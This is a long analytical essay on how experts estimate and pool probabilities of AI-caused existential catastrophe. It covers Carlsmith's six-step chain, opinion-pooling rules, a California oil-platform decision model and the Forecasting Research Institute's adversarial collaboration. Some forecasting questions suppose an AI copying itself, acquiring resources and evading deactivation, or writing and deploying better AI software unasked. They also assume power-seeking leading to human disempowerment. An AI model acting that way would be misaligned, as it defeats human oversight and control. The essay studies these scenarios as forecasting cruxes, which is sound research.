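Martin and colleagues point out that AI experts often give probabilities as far apart as 15% and 80%, a gap rarely seen between two meteorologists' forecasts of rain for the same day. They therefore represent the disagreement as a probability distribution over the experts' probabilities. This is part of what they call meta-uncertainty.

The model uses log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). On this scale 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 1.4 and 0.1% becomes about −6.9. For each of the six steps, the model fits a normal distribution centred on the reviewers' median answer, with the same variance as their log-odds. It then draws a value for each step, converts the values back into probabilities and multiplies them. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible totals.

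About a tenth of the fitted distribution is above 17%, and about a twentieth is above 27%. In another plot from the post, half of the distribution is below 1% and a tenth is above 15%. Martin and colleagues read these as shares of experts, so that about 10% of experts put the risk above 17%. But the fitted distribution has a smaller share of high estimates, and a larger share of very low ones, than the twelve reviewers' stated totals. Three reviewers, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Soares, stated totals above 17%, and only four stated totals below 1%.

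Twelve people are too few for the shares to match exactly, but the method is also biased in this direction. It draws each step independently, so an imaginary expert may combine Kokotajlo's view of alignment with Thorstad's view of disempowerment. Real pessimists tend to be pessimistic at several steps. Lifland and Kokotajlo each gave at least 75% for alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the answers probably aren't independent, but their model can't represent the connection.

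The fit is also sensitive to individual reviewers. Ten reviewers gave a number for alignment difficulty, and the standard deviation of their log-odds is about 2.5, but it would be about 1 without Thorstad's 0.1%. His answer may be right, but including it makes the simulated experts disagree far more than the other nine reviewers did.

Some of the spread may come from wording, since Open Philanthropy warned the reviewers that the claims were imprecisely defined. The reviewers also answered at different times, and AI changed a great deal over that period. The post dates the reviews to August 2022, but Leopold Aschenbrenner's copy of Open Philanthropy's questionnaire is from August 2021, and Carlsmith added Levinstein's review in July 2023.

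The distribution can also make the risk seem smaller. When Martin and colleagues add increasing uncertainty to each of Carlsmith's answers, the median total falls from 5% to about 0.75%. For example, suppose a chain has two steps and someone gives each a 50% probability, so the product is 25%. Now suppose she thinks the right probability for each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the two are independent, the product has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 9% and a 25% chance of being 81%. The median falls to 9%, but the mean is still 25%.

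Martin and colleagues argue that the mean is what matters for decisions, so the apparent fall in risk is an illusion. They rely on the fact that the mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, or E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y). If the steps are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean stays the same. But if both steps in the example deserved 10% or both deserved 90%, the product would be either 1% or 81%, and the mean would rise to 41%. Treating the answers as independent can therefore affect the mean as well as the spread.

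The illusion reverses if the chain lists the steps needed for survival, as Soares recommends. Extra uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival and makes catastrophe look more likely. Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) likewise argues that the structure of a "linear" model affects what an undecided person should conclude, and that the probability in the model it examines is higher than it first seems. Martin and colleagues think we should be uncertain about which framing is right, since it depends on the threat being considered. They suggest comparing Carlsmith's chain with a model in which several things must go right for humanity to survive, but their own model includes only Carlsmith's chain.

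### What an outside-view score measures

Martin and colleagues discuss five reference classes that could inform the outside-view scores. One treats AGI as a second intelligent species, which might displace humans as humans displaced other animals. Three others are the track records of predictions that humanity will face extinction, that society will change greatly, and that a technology will transform the economy. Many such predictions have failed. Extinction predictions may have failed partly because of "sleepwalk bias", the habit of underestimating how hard people will work to avoid a disaster once warned of it.

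The last class concerns whether this could be the most important century in history. Someone who regards herself as a random sample from all the people who will ever live should find that unlikely. The writer Holden Karnofsky replies that economic growth can't continue at its current rate for more than a few thousand years, so this period is unusual whatever happens.

A score based on such considerations may not be the same kind of quantity as the product of a chain. Carlsmith's 5% is the probability that a set of events happens by 2070. A user's outside-view score records how strongly some arguments support catastrophe by themselves, from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe). Martin and colleagues call this score a credence and compare it to likelihood in statistics. But a likelihood is the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis. Most people with flu have a fever, for example,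 but that doesn't mean a person with a fever is likely to have flu. If the score were a likelihood, averaging it with Carlsmith's 5% would make no sense.

A more charitable reading is that the score is the probability of catastrophe the user would give if she knew only the outside-view argument. This works reasonably well for the second-species argument, but poorly for doubts about reliability, which don't imply a probability of catastrophe. Suppose Emil thinks that three in four detailed forecasts of this kind are worthless. He should then give the chain a weight of one quarter and put the rest on the probability he would have given without it. If that is 1%, his estimate should be 0.25 × 11.6% + 0.75 × 1%, or about 3.7%. The weight already accounts for his distrust, so if he also enters a low score because of it, he counts it twice.

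The two estimates being averaged may also describe different outcomes. Carlsmith's chain covers only catastrophes from misaligned power-seeking, while the model labels the combined outside view "AI Existential Catastrophe". Dora could therefore express her worry about delegation by giving the chain a low probability and the outside view a high one. The final figure might then match her belief, but other users would mistake her worry about delegation for a judgement about historical base rates.

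The team doubts that anyone can combine inside and outside views in more than a superficial way, and calls its own outside-view methods simplistic. It also thinks it would be hard to defend an expected-utility calculation that used one probability pooled from such varied experts. The PIBBSS fellows' main objection was that the default weights favoured the chain too much. They recommended equal weight, partly because financial markets don't seem to expect transformative AI soon.

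### The oil platforms

Martin and colleagues believe that models can help people on opposite sides of a dispute, and they cite a case from California. By their account, environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been deadlocked for decades over how to decommission the oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Then a model, also built in Analytica, focused the discussion on specific assumptions, objectives and options. Twenty of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan, and the state passed a law that allowed it.

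Other sources support most of this story. Henrion (2015), in *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders*, writes that most stakeholders tended to support the plan, and almost all of them did according to Lumina's *From controversy to consensus*. Neither gives the count of 20 out of 22. Neither source is independent, because Lumina, which makes Analytica, built the model, and Henrion is Lumina's chief executive. But the study's client, the Ocean Science Trust, also credits the study with changes to the bill. The bill passed its final Assembly vote by 68 to 2, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2503* (2010).

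The leases required the operators to remove all 27 platforms completely. The main alternative was to cut each one off 85 feet below sea level and leave the rest as an artificial reef. The model scored both options on eight attributes, including cost, fish and marine mammals, and users set the importance of each. For the largest platform, partial removal scored higher under the standard weights. The only weight that could reverse this result when changed alone was the one on strict compliance with the lease.

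Before anyone ran the model, these organisations were already arguing about the same 27 structures and could agree on a short list of options and what those options might affect. They differed mainly over how much each effect mattered. Henrion found that seven of the eight importance weights affected the recommendation more than uncertainty about costs did. The camps in the AI debate are in nearly the opposite position. Both want humanity to survive, but they disagree about what will happen and which events could lead to a catastrophe. The platform engineers could also check their cost estimates against removals in the Gulf of Mexico, whereas there is no record of AI catastrophes to consult.

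The Californians also had savings to divide. Partial removal was cheaper than complete removal and preserved more marine life, so oil companies and many environmentalists could prefer it for different reasons. It would save more than half a billion dollars across all the platforms, and the proposal gave at least 55% of the savings to ocean conservation. There is no obvious comparable bargain for AI. Ada might think a policy that delays powerful systems is worthwhile, but someone who thinks the danger is negligible would see almost only drawbacks.

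Some opponents of the platform plan disagreed about the facts. The California State Assembly's *AB 2503 floor analysis* (2010) lists two organisations against the bill, the Environmental Defense Center and Sierra Club California. Hecht (2010) writes that opponents doubted the environmental benefits and worried about the long-term effects of leaving the large structures in the sea. The model's estimates of fish production and other effects didn't persuade everyone. The bill became law, but it relies on oil companies to apply, and the Santa Barbara Independent reports that no platform in state waters has become a reef under it.

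The oil-platform model compared plans, so an environmental group and an oil company could both rank partial removal first despite their different weights. The 2023 AI model doesn't compare plans, so its users can agree only on a probability of catastrophe, which is what they disagree about most.

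## Why does a combined probability belong to neither camp, and is that a fault?

Even if people never agree on a probability of catastrophe, someone else can combine their answers into one number. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, the median forecast of AI-caused existential catastrophe was 20% in the concerned camp and 0.12% in the skeptical camp.

A linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of several people's probabilities. With equal weights, it gives (20% + 0.12%) / 2 = 10.1%. A geometric pool of odds takes the geometric mean of the odds, p / (1 − p), which is the same as averaging the log-odds. The odds here are 0.25 and about 0.0012, and the square root of their product is 0.0173, or a probability of 1.7%.

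Neither camp chose the pooling rule, although the choice changes the total by a factor of six. A linear pool would give 1.7% only if it weighted the concerned camp at 8% and the skeptics at 92%. Switching rules therefore changes the total as much as largely dismissing the concerned camp would.

### Choosing between the rules

The linear pool hardly changes when a low forecast becomes even lower. If the skeptics' forecast were a hundred times smaller, the linear pool would fall only from 10.1% to 10.0%, while the geometric pool would fall from 1.7% to 0.17%. The geometric pool's sensitivity is useful if the skeptics have strong evidence for their extreme forecast, but harmful if they were careless about how small a number they chose.

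*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the linear pool for cases in which one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which. It also shows that the probabilities from a geometric pool of odds may not sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The geometric pool gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while the linear pool gives each a third. Rescaling the geometric results to 100% would make the probability of one event depend on whether anyone had asked about the others.

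In one counterexample from readers of the post, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The linear pool is about 1 in 100, which would make the tickets look like a bargain. Another reader wrote that averaging log-odds or taking the median does better on single yes-or-no questions, according to data from Metaculus, a forecasting site. But that evidence comes from questions whose answers are now known, and nobody can yet score the two camps in the same way.

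In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) conclude that no rule works for every occasion. A decision-maker who thinks one camp has roughly the right account of AI, but can't tell which, has good reason to use the linear pool. If she thinks each camp has noticed something the other missed, neither average is clearly right.

### Merging a chain with someone who has no steps

The two camps' totals at least refer to the same event. Combining estimates is harder when one person has a causal chain and the other doesn't. Felix, a skeptic, puts the risk at 0.12% because past predictions of human extinction have failed. He has never considered Carlsmith's six steps, whose probabilities multiply to 5.1%. For simplicity, we can ignore the estimates' different dates and suppose that Felix's figure covers only the kind of catastrophe that Carlsmith describes.

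An analyst who wants a single chain could leave Felix out, as happened in the 2023 model to reviewers who left steps blank. That would leave the result at 5.1%. To include him, the analyst has to fill in six answers for him that multiply to 0.12%. The table shows two ways to do this, along with the average of Felix's and Carlsmith's answers at each step.

| Step | Carlsmith | Felix, disagreeing only on alignment | Average | Felix, disagreeing evenly | Average |
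|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% | 65% | 34.8% | 49.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 42.8% | 61.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.93% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 30.7% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 65% | 65% | 34.8% | 49.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 40% | 40% | 21.4% | 30.7% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50.8% | 72.9% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.12% | 2.6% | 0.12% | 1.0% |

If Felix disagrees with Carlsmith only on alignment, his answer for that step must be 0.93%, which is 0.12% divided by the product of Carlsmith's other five answers. If he disagrees by the same factor on all six steps, each of his answers is about 53.5% of Carlsmith's, because 0.535 to the sixth power is 0.0234, the ratio of 0.12% to 5.1%.

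Both versions give Felix a belief about a subject he has said nothing about. In one, he agrees with Carlsmith about nearly everything but is almost sure that safe systems won't be much harder to build. In the other, he thinks there is about an even chance that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

The result could also be far outside this range. Spreading the disagreement evenly across the steps produces the lowest possible combined figure. The analyst would get the highest, 14.3%, by making Felix certain of the first five steps and giving the last one 0.12%. Felix would then be sure that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity, but he would expect it to turn out well. The combined estimate would be almost three times Carlsmith's, even though Felix's total is still 0.12%.

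Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, looks for a principled way to fill such gaps. He first shows that ignoring them can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen. One person gives them probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. Another gives the first two 20% and 60% and doesn't mention the third. Averaging the available answers gives 15%, 50% and 50%, which add up to 115%. The second person's answers commit her to 20% for the third event, so Pettigrew fills that in before averaging and gets 15%, 50% and 35%.

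Felix's total doesn't commit him to any particular answer about timelines or alignment. For such cases, Pettigrew recommends the least opinionated set of beliefs that fits the person's evidence and stated opinions. He measures how opinionated a set of beliefs is by its entropy, which is higher the more evenly it spreads probability over the possibilities. He reasons that a textbook author who reports scientists' views has a duty not to attribute more opinions to them than necessary.

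Even the least opinionated answers depend on how the analyst lists the possibilities. She might list the six places where the chain could break, plus the case where it doesn't, and divide Felix's remaining 99.88% equally among the six breaks. That implies a probability of 83% for the timelines step. Or she might list all 64 combinations of true and false steps and divide the 99.88% equally among the 63 without a catastrophe, which implies 49%. Averaging each step's probability with Carlsmith's would give a total of 4.9% with the first list and 1.7% with the second.

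Asking Felix to fill in the steps himself would be better, but he might change his total as a result. Pettigrew acknowledges that people who become aware of a new possibility may revise their opinions about the old ones. If Felix keeps his 0.12% and still declines to fill in the steps, the most accurate record is a blank with a note that he hasn't considered them, much like the record that Friedenberg and Halpern attach to each expert's model.

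### Why averaging step by step changes the total

Node-by-node averaging means averaging people's answers at each step and then multiplying the averages. It can give a strange total even when everyone answers every question. Suppose one expert gives the first step a probability of a₁ and the second step, given the first, a probability of b₁. Another expert gives a₂ and b₂. The product of their averages is

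(a₁ + a₂)/2 × (b₁ + b₂)/2 = (a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂)/4.

The average of their totals is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)/2, or (2a₁b₁ + 2a₂b₂)/4. Subtracting the product of the averages leaves (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)/4, which factors into (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4. So

product of averages = average of products − (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4.

Node-by-node averaging understates the linear pool when the same expert gives the higher answer at both steps, because the last term is then positive, and overstates it when each expert is higher at one step. The two methods give the same result only if the experts agree on at least one step, which is why putting all of Felix's disagreement on alignment difficulty gave the same 2.6% as averaging his total with Carlsmith's.

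| | First expert | Second expert | Average of totals | Node-by-node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert is higher at both steps | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% | 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% | 21% | 15% |
| Each expert is higher at one step | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | 9% | 15% |

In the bottom row, neither expert puts the risk above 10%, but the combined figure is 15%. No linear pool could produce that figure, whatever the weights.

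In the AI debate, averaging people's answers at each step and multiplying the results is more likely to understate the average of their totals than to overstate it, because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. Kokotajlo's six answers to Carlsmith's questions multiply to 43.5%, and Thorstad's multiply to almost zero. The average of their totals is 21.8%, but averaging their answers at each step and then multiplying gives 4.4%.

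The gap also depends on how finely someone divides the chain. Suppose Felix and Carlsmith keep their totals of 0.12% and 5.1%, and an analyst spreads the disagreement evenly over any number of steps. Node-by-node averaging gives 2.6% with one step, 1.7% with two, 1.4% with three, 1.0% with six and 0.9% with twelve. The result approaches 0.8%, the geometric mean of the two totals, as she adds more steps. She could therefore lower the combined risk by two-thirds by splitting the chain, without any new evidence about AI.

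A combined probability can depend even on the direction of an arrow in the model. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) gives an example with two events, A and B. One person gives A a 20% probability, and gives B 40% if A happens and 60% if it doesn't. The other gives A 80%, and gives B 80% if A happens and 30% if it doesn't. With the arrow from A to B, averaging their answers gives 50% for A and 60% for B if A happens, so the probability that both happen is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. With the arrow from B to A, the same beliefs are stated as a probability for B and a probability for A given B, and averaging those gives 33.3%. Directly averaging the two people's probabilities that both events happen gives 36%.

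Pennock and Wellman prove that any rule that combines probabilities separately at each node, including averaging, will sometimes give results that depend on the direction of the arrows. The only exceptions are rules that always copy one person or fail to preserve beliefs that everybody shares.

Linear pools have their own problem, because they can lose structure that the experts agree on. In *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List 2014), two experts agree that drought and political instability are independent but disagree about how likely each is. If an aid agency averages their probabilities for every combination of the two, drought and instability are no longer independent. They would stay independent only if the product of the experts' two disagreements were zero, as in the formula above.

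This dependence makes sense if it represents the agency's uncertainty about whom to trust. In the top row of the table, the linear pool gives the first step 50% and both steps 21%, so the second step has a probability of 42% given the first. The experts' own answers for that conditional probability average 30%. The first step is more likely if the first expert is right, so when it happens, the agency should trust that expert more and give the second step a higher probability.

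But the dependence is misleading if someone reads it as a causal claim, because neither expert thinks drought affects politics. Bradley and colleagues think pooling shouldn't overrule an independence that all the experts accept for causal reasons. They propose settling the causal graph first, then combining probabilities within it. Much of the disagreement in the AI debate is about the graph, so the first stage would be the harder of the two.

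Node-by-node averaging can usefully give a person more weight on some subjects than on others, whereas a linear pool of whole sets of beliefs gives each person the same weight on every subject. Bradley and colleagues point out that an aid agency would reasonably trust climatologists more about rainfall and political scientists more about conflict. Someone combining views about AI might similarly want to trust engineers more on timelines than on disempowerment. Averaging at each node allows this, but the total will still depend on how they divided the chain.

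### Putting a weight on each whole model

A decision-maker doesn't have to invent steps for Felix, or guess what he thinks about alignment, if she keeps his model separate from Carlsmith's. She gives each model a weight, which is her probability that the whole model is the right one to use, and takes the weighted average of their totals. The policymaker in Alrajeh and colleagues' work does this with causal models that she can't merge. With equal weights, Carlsmith's 5.1% and Felix's 0.12% give 2.6%.

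She can also change the weights as evidence comes in. Suppose two models start with equal weights, and both include an AI accident that does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2040. One model gives the accident a probability of 0.6, and the other gives it 0.1. If the accident happens, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to the event, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The first model's new weight is

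0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.857.

If 2040 passes without such an accident, the same calculation with 0.4 and 0.9 lowers the first model's weight to 0.308. Suppose the first model gives a 20% risk of catastrophe and the second gives 0.12%, and that neither figure depends on whether the accident happens. The combined risk would rise from 10.1% to 17.2% after an accident and fall to 6.2% without one.

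The update is undefined if one model has no probability for the event. Felix's model concerns the record of past predictions and doesn't include accidents, so it provides no number to use in place of the 0.1. If the accident happened, entering zero for him would reduce his model's weight to zero, entering 0.01 would raise the other model's weight to 98%, and entering 0.6 would leave the weights equal. With any of these numbers, the analyst would again be inventing a belief for Felix, this time about an accident.

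Felix could probably estimate the chance of an accident if someone asked him. The weight would then measure trust in his judgement as a whole, including opinions that play no part in his argument about extinction. A bad guess about accidents would reduce the weight given to his view, even if his argument about past predictions were sound.

The weights in a linear pool also need to be updated when new evidence arrives. Suppose both camps agree that some new evidence is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The concerned camp's 20% becomes 50%, and the skeptics' 0.12% becomes 0.48%. Averaging the new forecasts with equal weights gives 25.2%, but applying the evidence directly to the original pool of 10.1% gives 30.9%. Updating the weights removes the discrepancy, because the concerned camp gave the evidence a higher probability and so deserves more weight.

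The geometric pool gives 6.5% whether the beliefs are pooled before or after they are updated on the evidence, without any change in the weights. Elkin and Pettigrew explain why this property, called external Bayesianity, can matter. If a court judged a company's liability by its directors' pooled belief that a product would cause harm, the verdict shouldn't depend on which step the court did first. However, because the geometric pool's weights are fixed, a camp keeps its influence even if it predicted the evidence badly.

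### Does it matter that nobody holds the number?

An average is usually nobody's view. If one meteorologist gives a 60% chance of rain and another gives 80%, people accept 70% even though neither of them said it. The right answer can even be outside the experts' range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes two experts who both start at 50% and collect independent evidence that lowers each of their estimates to 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by three to one, so the combined evidence favours "no" by nine to one, and someone who knew this should say 10%.

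The linear pool's Brier score is also never worse than the average of its members' scores, whatever happens. Pettigrew uses this score to measure accuracy. For one event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| | Concerned, 20% | Skeptical, 0.12% | Members' mean score | Linear pool, 10.1% | Geometric pool, 1.7% |
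|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0.640 | 0.998 | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.966 |
| No catastrophe | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.000 |

The linear pool beats the mean score by about 0.01 in both rows, which is the square of half the distance between the two forecasts. The geometric pool isn't guaranteed to beat the mean score, and does much worse than it if a catastrophe happens.

This is a fairly weak defence, because whichever camp turns out to be closer to the truth will always beat the linear pool. The guarantee is useful to someone who can't tell which camp that will be, but it gives a confident skeptic no reason to move towards 10%. Node-by-node averaging doesn't have the guarantee. In the earlier example, it gave a combined figure of 15% for two experts whose totals were 8% and 10%, which scores worse than either expert's total if the event doesn't happen.

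The fact that neither camp believes a combined probability isn't a good objection to it. It would be much worse if the probability changed when someone split one step of a model into two. The linear pool of whole models avoids that fault but has two others.

One drawback of an average is that it hides how much the forecasters disagree. Two forecasters who both say 10.1% have the same average as one who says 20% and one who says 0.12%, but the second pair have much more to learn from finding out who is right. If the concerned camp's account proved correct, the estimate would double, and if the skeptics' did, it would fall by a factor of more than 80. A government that saw only 10.1% might not realise that research to distinguish the two accounts was worth funding.

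Elkin and Pettigrew discuss an alternative that represents the group's opinion as a range. If one person says 20% and another says 40%, the group's probability is the whole interval between them. For the two camps, the interval would run from 0.12% to 20%, which shows the size of the disagreement. But it would also make 10% a serious candidate for the group's probability, when most of the support may be near the ends. Listing the two forecasts and the arguments behind them would describe the disagreement better than the interval or the average.

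The other fault is that a combined probability doesn't come with a causal story, so no one can use it to predict what a policy would do. Pooling Ada's and Cleo's totals, for example, gives 6%, but a policymaker can't use that figure to decide whether to end the race between developers or impose the testing regime. She would have to pool their forecasts under each policy. With equal weights, the average risk is 3.5% if she ends the race and 3.6% under the testing regime, so she should narrowly prefer to end the race.

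We can also estimate an average benefit across Carlsmith's and Felix's models, even though Felix's doesn't include alignment. Suppose a research programme would reduce Carlsmith's estimate for alignment difficulty from 40% to 10%. His total would fall from 5.1% to 1.3%, a benefit of about 3.9 percentage points. Felix's total is only 0.12%, so the programme can't reduce it by more than 0.12 points. If the programme can't increase Felix's total either, the average benefit must be between 1.9 and 2.0 points.

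Merging the two into one chain gives a much less certain answer. If Felix disagrees only on alignment, reducing the averaged answer from 20.5% to 10% lowers the combined risk by 1.3 points. If he spreads his disagreement evenly across the chain, reducing it from 30.7% to 10% lowers the risk by 0.7 points. The estimated benefit nearly halves between the two cases because of beliefs Felix never expressed.

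The best reply to these complaints is that somebody has to decide. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the examples of a panel of climate experts, which may need a compromise view for its report to the government, and a jury, which may need a collective opinion so that the court can reach a verdict. A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety can't wait for the two camps to agree. If the same choice is best at both 0.12% and 20%, the government doesn't need a combined number. But if a measure is worth its cost only when the risk is above 5%, it does need one, and if it refused to name one, it would still end up either adopting the measure or not.

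For such a decision-maker, the linear pool follows from ordinary reasoning about expected harm. If she thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, and a catastrophe would do harm H, the expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2H + 0.5 × 0.0012H = 0.1006H. She would get the same result by using a probability of 10.06%, which is her own estimate and which neither camp has to accept.

A combined probability that belongs to neither camp becomes somebody's view only if someone is willing to adopt it. Unlike a jury or a board of directors, the concerned and skeptical camps have no joint decision to make. Pettigrew's argument for filling gaps applies to groups that act as a single agent, and he leaves open whether the same method suits a summary of people's opinions. Calling 10.1% "what forecasters think" would therefore be wrong, even if it were a sensible figure for a minister to use.

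A decision-maker who adopts the combined probability is also responsible for its weights. In what Pennock and Wellman call the "supra-Bayesian" approach, she treats the experts' opinions as evidence and updates her own beliefs on them. To do this properly, she would have to judge how likely the skeptics would be to say 0.12% if AI were very dangerous, and how likely the concerned camp would be to say 20% if it weren't. Equal weights are a substitute for those judgements. Reducing the concerned camp's weight from 50% to 10% would lower her estimate from 10.1% to 2.1%.

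## Can the camps share forecasting questions when they do not share a model?

A combined probability doesn't show what would change either camp's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried asking people in both camps how likely some observable event is, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened. People can answer these questions without changing their models. Felix, who has no causal steps for an analyst to average, could still answer both about an AI accident. If the camps expect different things in the next few years, they can wait and see who has to revise their forecast.

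### A tournament and its sequel

The Institute began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, a slightly larger gap in proportional terms. Neither group persuaded the other much, though they often agreed about what AI would do in the short term. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had little exposure to the arguments for concern, and others that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics.

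Rosenberg and his co-authors tested these suspicions in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. They recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and eleven concerned participants, who were expected to put it above 10%. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their own. The participants debated on a private forum and met in pairs on video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg and several co-authors published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

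The participants forecast a narrower outcome than Carlsmith's. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below a million for at least a million years. As with the tournament's extinction question, permanent rule by AI systems wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered a forecast during the project, partly because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than extinction or collapse.

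Two months of argument changed the forecasts little. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had reacted to AI since the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything a skeptic had said.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the two camps' lists largely matched. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one exception. The concerned participants' list of arguments for concern began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which the skeptics' version omitted. The skeptics' list for their own side began with the claim that extinction requires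 many things to go wrong. The skeptics may not have fully understood the other side's view on whether to build the chain for catastrophe or for survival, which Soares and Carlsmith also disputed.

### What an answer is worth

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour. Almost all the questions had a deadline of 2030. For each one, a participant gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was yes. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe after a "no" from these and the participant's overall forecast.

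A forecasting question is most useful when the event could plausibly happen and would change someone's forecast if it did. Averaging the possible changes doesn't help rank questions, because the upward and downward movements, weighted by their probabilities, always cancel. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of the risk would be 28% if that happened and 15.7% if it didn't, and the weighted average is her original estimate (0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%).

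Their "value of information" therefore measures how far each answer would move her on a logarithmic scale, where a move in either direction counts as positive. An Effective Altruism Forum post on joint work with Rajashree Agrawal, *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, gives the formula in code. If u is her current probability of catastrophe and x is her probability after an answer, the size of the move is

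D(x, u) = x log(x/u) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − u)).

The value of the question is the average of the two moves, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. With logarithms to base 10, a "yes" moves Alice by 0.00797 and a "no" by 0.00267, so the value is

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, so the researchers divide it by the value of finding out whether the catastrophe happens, which is the most she could learn from any question. For someone who gives the catastrophe a 20% chance, that maximum is 0.217. The question about self-copying AI is worth 2.1% of the maximum, which puts it among the better questions for the concerned group.

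The maximum is much lower for skeptics. Someone at 0.1% has about a seventieth as much uncertainty to resolve as someone at 25%. She also can't expect to change her mind by much, since her possible future forecasts have to average to her present one. If she gave more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, her forecast today would already be above 0.1%.

A question can also be uninformative to someone who takes the risk fairly seriously. In an example from *adversarial collab*, the Forecasting Research Institute's data archive for the study, Eve gives a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. She puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not the attack happens, so learning the answer would not change her estimate.

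### Each camp watches for different things

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests whether advanced AI systems have dangerous abilities. "Risk" is the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100.

| By 2030 | Concerned: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Skeptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
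| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% for extinction from AI | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
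| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 10% | 30% | 20.7% | 2% | 0.21% | 0.1% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The highest-value question for each camp was whether people like its own members would change their minds. The five alignment researchers include Soares, Nanda and Shah, whose views on Carlsmith's chain differ widely. If three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their own to 6%, but the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people expect trusted peers to change their minds only when important new information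 appears. If so, these questions help predict opinion, but they don't identify that information, and nobody would change their mind if everyone in a camp waited for the others to do so first.

Apart from the questions about peers, the concerned group learned most from questions about alignment and about war between major powers. The skeptics learned most from questions about technology that could kill everyone and about AI systems caught seeking power. This fits the skeptics' arguments, since many of them thought killing every human would be very hard and doubted that AI would seek power by default. A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but make no difference to the median skeptic, whose view didn't depend on the theoretical problem.

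The question about an AI that writes better AI is close to recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* still disagreed about whether recursive self-improvement was a crux, even after a joint statement. Here, a "yes" would have made every participant except one more worried, and would not have changed that one participant's level of worry. But both camps thought a "yes" was unlikely by 2030, so neither expected to learn much from the question.

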